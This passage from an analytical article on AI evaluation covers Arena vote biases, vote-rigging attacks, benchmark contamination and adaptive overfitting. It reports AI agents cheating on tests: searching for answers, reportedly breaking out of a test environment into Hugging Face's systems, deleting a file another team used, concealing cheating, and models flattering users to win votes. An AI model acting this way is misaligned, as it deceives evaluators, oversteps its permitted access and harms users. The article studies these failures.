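| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Layout affected some models' rankings more than its small weights suggest. Adjusting for length alone would have moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th place, while adjusting for layout alone would have moved it to eighth.

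Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

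The adjustment can only remove the effects of features that someone has measured, and the four standard features don't include cheerfulness, confidence or flattery. When Arena added tone and emojis to the adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Adjusting for length can also remove too much. LMSYS acknowledged that a model that explains its reasoning step by step may give an answer that is both longer and more likely to be right. The calculation can then attribute to length some votes that the model earned by being correct, and models that usually write long answers lose points they deserved. LMSYS proposed randomised trials because past votes alone cannot show whether a model won through length or correctness.

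The weights also vary with the voters and their requests. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default on its web search leaderboard after noticing that style affected those votes differently. In the first round of the RSI Arena study, lists and bold text had larger weights than length. In the second round, length had the largest weight and bold text had none. Each round had about a thousand votes, so some of that change may be due to chance.

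A style-controlled score poorly predicts what people will choose when they see the answers as written. Huang and colleagues compared agent-made assistants with one that NVIDIA had made from the same base model. In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant was level with the best agent-made one after style control, at 1,054 points to 1,061. But in 65 extra battles between the two, NVIDIA's won 39 and lost 18.

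### How votes compare with tests and experts

Votes broadly agree with benchmarks overall, but not with every individual benchmark. Huang and colleagues ranked the ten agent-made assistants by people's ratings and by overall progress on 12 benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings. For the AIME 2026 mathematics competition alone, the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.10. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth in the human ratings, partly because it used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and left people with short or forced answers. With only ten assistants, correlations below about 0.65 could be chance. These assistants also differed far more in quality than the leaders of a public ranking do, which makes the rankings more likely to agree.

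The ranking of leading models can depend heavily on which requests are counted. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared votes on all requests with votes on expert-level ones in December 2025, with style control on. Across all requests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert requests, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, a lead of 105 points, so Opus should win about 65 of every 100 votes between them. Only 5.5% of requests count as expert-level, so the general ranking barely reflected this gap. The expert scores still come from votes, and the site selects these requests by their depth and specificity, so the scores don't prove that Opus was more often correct. They do show that two models can please the general public about equally and still differ greatly on difficult questions.

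The most direct comparison of votes with correctness came in July 2026, when Arena examined more than 2 million factual claims that models had made in its battles. Software extracted each claim that could be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimated the probability that it was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. Across models, accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation. Arena now offers an optional ranking in which accuracy has a weight of 25%. When accuracy was given more weight, OpenAI's models stayed level or rose, Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

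The weak correlation means that a model's place in the preference ranking is weak evidence of how often its statements are true. It does not mean that voters prefer falsehoods. A model can avoid errors by making few claims, and voters rightly dislike answers that tell them nothing. The checkers are also models, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes their checks as more pedantic than an ordinary person's would be.

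Surge judged the voters more harshly, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. If every vote had picked one of two answers, random choices would have matched Surge's slightly more often than the voters' did. But Surge did not explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or how often its judges agreed with one another, and it now publishes a competing leaderboard. The 0.73 correlation in the RSI Arena study also suggests that votes are better than random, though many voters in that study were attending a research conference and may have been more careful than the public.

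Careless voting by itself does less damage than Surge implies. If some visitors vote at random, every win rate moves towards 50% and the gaps between models shrink, but the order stays the same on average. A bias that most voters share, such as a preference for long answers, does not average out no matter how many votes the site collects.

### The case for asking users

Arena's defenders argue that what people prefer is worth measuring for its own sake. Much of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. In the RSI Arena study, the most common requests were for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics. Arena thinks rankings should reward style to some extent, because clear writing is part of doing such work well. It also argues against ranking by accuracy alone, because most people would choose an informative answer that is 90% true over an entirely true one that says almost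 nothing, unless the stakes were very high.

An exam can mark an answer wrong because of its format, even when a human reader could judge its content. One of the ten assistants scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, mostly because it left out the required last line in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers.

Memorisation also helps less with open questions than with a published exam. There is no answer key to train a model on, and new visitors keep bringing new requests, as Arena's *Our Response* stressed in its dispute with Singh and colleagues. This advantage is limited, because some requests recur from month to month and a model can learn what voters like without memorising any answer.

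### Tuning to voters and gaming the vote

Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability that a test is meant to measure, so whether a developer is gaming the Arena depends on the Arena's purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model on votes until visitors love its answers, then releases that same model to everyone. If the Arena is meant to measure what visitors prefer, the model has improved at what the Arena measures, and customers receive the model that earned the rank. Most businesses tune their products to users in this way. Meta's chat-tuned Maverick was different because customers could not get it.

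The developer would still mislead people if it cited the rank as evidence of better reasoning. In the second round of the RSI Arena study, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in style-controlled ratings, but benchmark results barely changed, and the changes in ratings were unrelated to the changes in benchmark results. Singh and colleagues had similarly found that training on Arena data raised a model's ArenaHard results but not its exam score. Surge AI quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that some teams were getting "better LM Arena models" rather than better models overall.

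Longer answers did not account for all of the assistants' gains, however. The assistant that gained the most went from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508, but another gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before. The highest-rated agent-made assistant cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place.

Suppose a model gains votes by being friendlier and is no less accurate. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. The top ten models in November 2026 were within 26 points of one another, so friendliness could decide their order if tone really causes the difference. This isn't gaming either, because the voters got something they wanted without losing accuracy. But a company that wants a model to process invoices doesn't need friendliness, and should look at a ranking that adjusts for tone.

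An answer can win votes by agreeing with a person's mistake. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one of Surge's examples, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this "a thrilling challenge" and gave a plan with sample portfolios. The losing answer said it was mathematically impossible.

A useful test is whether voters would stand by their choice after learning the truth. Someone who enjoyed a warm and accurate answer would, but someone who had put their savings into the five-year plan would not. Winning votes by agreeing with voters' errors fails this test and so counts as gaming, and releasing the same model to everyone makes the harm worse. A developer can game votes this way without planning to, because if voters reward agreement, training on their votes will make the model more agreeable.

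Surge's examples show that flattery sometimes wins, but not how often. Surge also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high Arena rank was a major cause of ChatGPT's excessive flattery in 2025. According to that report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Surge's account is second-hand, Surge competes with Arena, and the account does not separate the leaderboard's effect from the effects of OpenAI's other training choices.

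Arena's corrections address only part of this. Style control does not measure whether an answer agrees with the user. The accuracy check would penalise invented facts about shares, but it does not cover opinions, so a model could call every amateur writer's draft a masterpiece without penalty.

### Fake votes

The Arena hides models' names to prevent vote rigging, but models have recognisable habits, and researchers have shown that software can often tell them apart. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and several universities simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 dishonest votes. Casting them would have taken about 206,000 battles, because any one model appears in only a small share of battles. Low-ranked models needed about 30% as many votes to rise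 a few places.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The Bradley–Terry model calculates all scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the favoured model to appear. In a simulation built on 1.7 million real votes, hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, small models well below the top rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only battles that included the favoured model. Under more realistic conditions, with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

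The weakness comes from the ranking method, not from careless management by one site. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them. Bradley–Terry rankings behave similarly, and in both systems the presence of a weak candidate can change the order of two stronger ones. In tests on about 100,000 Arena votes, dishonest voting alone raised models by up to 20 places, and a combination of methods raised them by up to 45. The largest gains required rigged votes equal to about a tenth of the total, while gains of two or three places required less than 2%. The live text ranking has about 90 times as many votes, so moving an established model there should be much harder, though a new model with few votes is more exposed.

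Arena already used bot detection and limited how fast people could vote, and the Google-led team worked with it to add logins and puzzles that are hard for software to solve. In July 2025 Arena tightened its filters for repeated requests, which now remove about 10% of votes, and for attempts to make models reveal their identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. That September it began discarding votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

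These measures make an attack more expensive but can't rule one out, since a rich attacker could hire many real people. Min and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects votes contradicting the models' past results. Their best attacks still raised a model by more than six places, and such a filter would also discard honest votes for unexpected winners. In early 2025 the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, although a careful attacker's votes would look much like anyone else's.

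## Leaked answers, in training data and during the test

Benchmarks with answer keys don't depend on voters' tastes, but their answers can leak. Language models are trained on trillions of words, many of them from public websites, where most benchmarks are also posted. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can get a question right because the question was in its training data, and its score then overstates how well it would do on similar new questions.

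The size of the error depends on how many questions leaked and how much the model gained from them. Suppose a share q of the questions leaked, and the model solves a share m of those when it would otherwise have solved a share p. Its score is too high by

q × (m − p)

If a tenth of the questions leaked and the model solves 95% of those instead of the 60% it would have solved without the leak, its score is 3.5 points too high. A leak adds less if the model would have solved most of the leaked questions anyway, or if it retained little of what it saw.

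### Copies, rewordings, solutions and practice

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of the benchmark in the training data. Researchers post their benchmarks online, other people quote the questions in papers and blog posts, and developers' web crawlers collect all of it. Many benchmarks include a "canary string", a unique marker that lets developers find and remove copies. This works only if the copy still has the marker and the developer looks for it.

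A rewording is the same question in other words or another language. People used to have to write rewordings themselves, but developers now use language models to rewrite and translate large amounts of training text, which can produce many versions of a leaked question without anyone noticing.

A solution can also leak without its question. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, come from real bugs in public software that programmers fixed years ago. The repaired code is online whether or not anyone copies the benchmark, often with release notes that explain the change. A model trained on a later version of the software has therefore been trained on the answer.

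Training on similar tasks is different from training on leaked answers, because it doesn't reveal the answer to any test question. Many benchmarks even include a training set that developers may use freely, alongside the test set used for scoring. But this training can still make a score misleading, because a model can improve on the benchmark without reasoning any better elsewhere. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined the published training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 and found material that works like extra samples from well-known reasoning benchmarks. Improvement limited to the benchmark is overfitting, and fixing it requires a broader test rather than the removal of leaked questions.

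### Accident, negligence and intent

Contamination is an accident if it happens despite the checks a competent developer would run, and negligence if the developer skipped those checks. It is cheating if the developer knew about the leaked questions and used them, or left them in, to raise the score.

The score can't distinguish these cases, since the same leaked questions raise it by the same amount whatever the motive. Training records are more useful because they can show how the questions got in, which filters the developer ran, and whether someone trained the model on the leaked questions more often than on other text. It also helps to know which benchmarks leaked, because a developer trying to inflate its results would favour the tests it planned to report, while a software fault would let in tests that nobody intended to use.

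Outsiders rarely have any of this for the leading models, because their developers keep the training data secret. Nobody outside Meta could check the company's denial that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. If a developer learns of a leak and keeps advertising the inflated score, the claim is misleading even if the leak was an accident.

### How researchers look for leaks

The most direct way to check for leaks is to search the training data for text from the test. A program cuts each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and flags the question if any run appears in the training data. A match that long is seldom a coincidence, although famous quotations and standard phrases cause false alarms. The search misses all translations and most rewordings, since changing one word in every ten leaves no 13-word run intact.

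Researchers can instead measure how closely each question resembles the training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two public coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least like the training data. Leaked answers may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of public code may also be common and easy.

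If the training data are secret, a tester can give a model part of a question and ask for the rest. A model that completes an unusual sentence word for word was almost certainly trained on it. This test can mislead if the missing part is easy to guess, and it doesn't show whether the text came from the benchmark or from another page with the same words. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the question, because a model can benefit from text that it can't reproduce.

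The third method compares old questions with newly written ones. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, wrote roughly 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on the original. For a model that gets 80% right, the difference between its scores on two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so luck can't explain a fall of 8. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

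School arithmetic is too easy to be a good test of current models. LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming by recording when each problem appeared, so that testers can count only problems newer than a model's training data. DeepSWE's tasks are also newly written, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 67.4% of them, although its predecessor, Fable 5, had solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified. This difference doesn't establish that answers leaked, because DeepSWE's tasks may simply be harder. GSM1k avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of its questions to that of the older set, but doing so is much more laborious for tasks that take hours. Once new questions are published, they can also end up in the training data of later models.

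Contamination is a weak explanation for the general rise in scores. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, Mathis (2025) found that it modestly raised scores on mathematics problems at certain levels of difficulty, but judged it unlikely to be the main cause of recent advances in mathematical reasoning. Still, a gain of a few points from leaked answers can change which model ranks first.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

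OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of an older one. Each task gives a model a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix, and hidden automatic tests check whether it works. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the older tasks, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500. Launch announcements soon regularly included scores on the benchmark.

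On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected working fixes. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other seven had assorted problems.

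OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a model, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%, and a model that failed every faulty task could score at most 84%.

Leaked answers help more when tests are faulty. A programmer who has only the description can't know which function name a test requires, but a model trained on the finished software may reproduce it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and its tests required an option that the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option's name and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

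Four months later, Anthropic reported a score of 95% for Fable 5, which looks odd given the number of faulty tasks. Fable 5 failed 25 of the 500 tasks, so even if all 25 were faulty, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers were too pessimistic about some of them, or Fable 5 was good at guessing what the programmers on these projects would do. It may also have remembered the real repairs, but we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

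To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, the real repair and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. A second model judged how much each answer revealed. For the most serious cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 produced the repair after receiving part of a sentence about what Django should do when a username is missing. A good programmer could have guessed much of the repair, although it included a condition about the password that the hint didn't mention. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which nobody could do by reasoning alone. But the comment was in the code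 before the repair, so the quote shows that Opus had seen the software, not necessarily the solution. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifying number and returned details of the description and the exact change. This is strong evidence that it had seen the answer, though not necessarily in the benchmark, because the number also identifies the change in Django's public records.

OpenAI published these examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. The examples show that the leading models of three companies had seen some of the material, which is good reason to distrust small leads. They are not enough to support OpenAI's broader conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world ability, because they don't show how many points of a score came from memory.

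The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals that do well on it. But OpenAI's evidence began with its own model, and anyone can compare the quoted answers with the public code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer leaks and no complete fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited those tasks, judged about 30% of them broken and retracted its recommendation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI didn't publish task-by-task verdicts for either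 audit, so nobody else can calculate a score on the sound tasks alone.

Developers had already begun adding warnings to their coding scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro score to note signs of memorisation. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

### Soofi S and the GPQA questions

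In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, a German and English language model funded by the German government. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) reported that the model had the highest average scores in both languages among fully open models, those whose developers publish both the weights and details of the training data.

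The training data included QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 well-known benchmarks. It made up only about 0.05% of the second-stage training data, and other developers use similar collections. But people outside the consortium inspected the published data and found that QA-base also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, in English and machine-translated German. Some were from GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions on which Soofi S had scored 43.4%.

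Droste and colleagues confirmed the finding in a revised report and traced the cause. GPQA has no practice set, and all its questions are in one file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software used that label to select training data. The researchers said this did not excuse the mistake, because checking the label was their job.

Everything known about the case points to negligence rather than intent. The same fault had let three other benchmarks into the training data, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, and the consortium had not reported a score on any of them. It had also published the data that exposed the mistake, which someone cheating would be unlikely to do. But GPQA was on the consortium's own list of tests, and anyone who read the benchmark's description would have seen that it had no practice questions.

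The researchers had watched the model's scores during training and seen nothing unusual. Over the second stage, GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points, and the science part of MMLU rose by 9.0 points. A small number of reworded questions, spread through trillions of words, had produced a rise that looked like ordinary learning.

Estimating the effect on the final scores is harder. The best comparison is with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same internal design but different training data and scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Soofi S's average lead over Nemotron in English fell from 1.8 points in the original report to 0.6 in the revised one, while its lead in German grew from 4.2 points to 4.6. These changes don't isolate the effect of the leak, because dropping GPQA also removes credit for any science Soofi S had legitimately learned, and the consortium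 withdrew another group of tests at the same time. The model can't have memorised much, since it got more than half of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong.

The consortium removed GPQA from the averages of all 16 models in its comparison and reported that their order had not changed. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the team also made about 152,000 individual results available for checking. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions it had never published and reported that the results held up. This is useful evidence, though Ellamind is not neutral. However, the consortium's own report shows that Soofi S beat Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP but scored 31.0% to Nemotron's 38.1% on LBPP, a coding test designed with contamination in mind. Leaks in the older tests could produce that pattern, and so could a weakness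 on less familiar problems.

The consortium now also checks each practice set against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which addresses the cause. It will search its training data for text that overlaps with the tests too, but that search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because they were rewordings and translations.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, argued that the incident shows the open approach working. He is right about this, because if a company with secret data had made the same mistake, outsiders would have seen only a good science score. Such cases don't show that open developers are more careless than closed ones, since open developers' mistakes are much easier to find.

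### Answers obtained during the test

A model that never saw the answers in training can still find them during the test. The risk is greatest for agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves with tools such as a web browser. Some benchmarks have to allow a browser because they measure how well a model searches the web.

*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a post by Anthropic, describes how the model took BrowseComp, a 1,266-question test of finding obscure facts online. According to pkm-wiki, a public notebook that summarises the post, several copies of the model working together got the answers to 11 questions from material about the benchmark itself. Most of these answers had leaked through papers and blog posts that quoted them. In two cases the model worked out which test it was taking and then obtained the answers. Agents can also add to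 the problem as they search, because some shopping sites create a permanent page for any search query, even one that matches no product. An agent's attempts at a question can therefore remain online for later agents to read.

Anthropic corrected two scores. It reran the 11 questions with the leaks blocked, and Opus solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check of the results for a single copy of the model found three cases that the first check had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong, and that score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Each correction changed the score by three questions, about a quarter of the standard error.

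The problem is much larger on cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer system, within set rules. It defined cheating as any step that broke the rules or went beyond the task to take a shortcut, such as searching the web for the answer. All five models it examined tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of these attempts failed, so the rates don't measure how much cheating raised the scores.

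*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raises scores. Dreadnode, a security company, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and inspected every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the usual score would have been about 15 points higher. Telling the models not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The 26.1% figure may understate the models' ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it, as Opus did with eight of the 11 BrowseComp questions. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of the records it examined.

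In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA (2026).

The broadest comparison of models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security start-up that began publishing its test results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of the tracker's figures with others that InternetUA reported.

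| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Readers can't use these rates to discount other scores, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and its definition of cheating covers much more than finding answers. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. The table doesn't show that any of Gemini 3.8 Flash's passes on DeepSWE were false. But a model that takes shortcuts in most of Gray Swan's scenarios may also take them on a public benchmark, so a careful buyer would want to know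 whether anyone had inspected the runs.

### How a developer can report a false score in good faith

Most agent benchmarks use automatic grading that checks only the final result. A model therefore gets the same credit for a correct answer it found on a leaked page as for one it worked out itself. The developer could read the record of each run, but a single run can have hundreds of steps and a launch can involve thousands of runs.

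AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An inflated total score may not look suspicious either, because developers expect a new model to beat the old one. Engineers usually look for a fault in the setup when a score is surprisingly low but have less reason to look when they are pleased with it, so errors that lower a score are more likely to be caught before launch than errors that raise it.

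A developer in this position has made a false claim without lying, though it may have been careless. Before the audits of 2026, a company could reasonably have believed that cheating was too rare to matter. That excuse is now weak for any test on which agents can reach the web. Checking is also feasible. 茄子 (2026), in the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, reports that AISI reviews a model's runs by hand before publishing the results.

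A developer that checks one test for cheating may not check another. Anthropic subtracted three questions from each BrowseComp score in its report on Opus 4.6. According to Kouremetis, the same report gave a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without any audit for cheating.

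## Whether a test wears out with use

A test can lose its value even if no answers leak and no agent cheats. Suppose a developer tests a model, changes it in response to the score and tests it again. Some changes that raise the score will be real improvements, and others will just happen to suit those questions. After many rounds, the model may do better on the test than on new questions of the same kind. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. It can inflate a score far more than picking the luckiest of several finished variants, because the developer uses the earlier scores to shape each new entry.

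### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed how far feedback alone can raise a worthless entry's score. They studied contests like those on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to predict hidden answers. During a contest, Kaggle scores every submission on one part of the hidden answers and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It uses the other part to decide the final ranking.

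Suppose that every answer is yes or no and that the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them. An attacker who never reads the questions can take these steps:

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and note the scores. Nearly all will be within 2 points of 50%.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%. About 200 remain, with an average score of 50.6%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

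The final list will score about 57% on the 4,000 public questions, because each remaining list is right slightly more often than wrong on them and the majority vote combines these 200 small advantages. On any other questions, the final list is still pure guesswork.

For k submissions and n questions, the excess over 50% grows roughly in proportion to

√(k/n)

Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the excess, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it. The table compares this attack with picking the highest-scoring random list, again for 4,000 questions.

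| Random lists submitted | Luckiest single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |

Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often teams could submit. It also rounded scores, but only to about five decimal places. To stop this attack on a test of n questions, the rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions.

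The attack is weaker when questions have more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) proves that the largest possible inflation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of possible answers, as long as there are not too many submissions.

### How the Ladder limits feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Suppose the margin is 1 point and a team's best score is 70%. If the team's next entry scores 70.6% or 64%, the team sees 70%. If the entry scores 71.4%, the team sees 71%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

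The guessing attack depends on telling slightly lucky lists from slightly unlucky ones, and the Ladder hides that difference. With a 1-point margin, a team can see its score improve at most about 100 times, however often it submits. A guesser will see far fewer improvements, because each one makes the next harder to reach by luck.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score shown stays, with high probability, below a limit that grows roughly as

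(log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 26%. The Ladder paper also proves that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n), so a better method could still have a lower limit than the Ladder's.

A good margin is hard to choose before a contest starts, so the researchers designed a second version that calculates one from the entries. It compares a new entry with the previous best, question by question, and requires an improvement of about one standard error. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The ranking barely changed. A few of the top ten teams swapped places, but their scores were too close for the swaps to mean much, so honest competitors would have lost little. However, there was little overfitting in that contest, so the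 evidence that the Ladder protects a leaderboard comes from the proof and from simulated attacks.

The guarantee weakens if one participant opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes an attack and an improved leaderboard method that withstands it better than earlier methods do.

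The Ladder works only if an operator controls the scoring, which is its larger limitation for AI benchmarks. A developer that has downloaded a benchmark with its answers can score its models privately as often as it likes.

### Ten years of ImageNet and 120 contests

The theory describes the worst case. To see what happened in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). By then, researchers had been tuning their programs to the same test images for almost a decade. The team repeated the original procedure to gather 10,000 new images, taking photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and giving paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels.

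Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, which looked like strong evidence of overfitting. But the models stayed in almost the same order, as these five show.

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

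The later models lost slightly less than the earlier ones. If feedback had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each point a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images, the figure was about 1.7.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To check, they built three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. One used the images that the most workers had recognised as fitting the label, and average accuracy on it was 2 points higher than on the original test. On the version that most closely matched the original, average accuracy was 12 points lower. A seemingly minor choice of images could therefore explain the entire fall. They could not rule out that reusing the old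 test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would have left the models' ranking unchanged.

Kaggle's contests make it easier to separate the two explanations. The site usually splits the hidden answers at random, so the public part and the final part differ in difficulty only by chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting. The busiest contest scored by simple accuracy had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public answers. With yes-or-no questions, one attacker making that many random submissions could have gained about 8 points on the public part, but public and final scores were nearly the same, even among the top tenth of entries.

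In other contests, the top entries' public scores were sometimes too high, but usually by about a point or less. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps. One of these had not split its answers properly, three had a public or final test of 90 to 209 questions, and one had drawn all its data from seven people.

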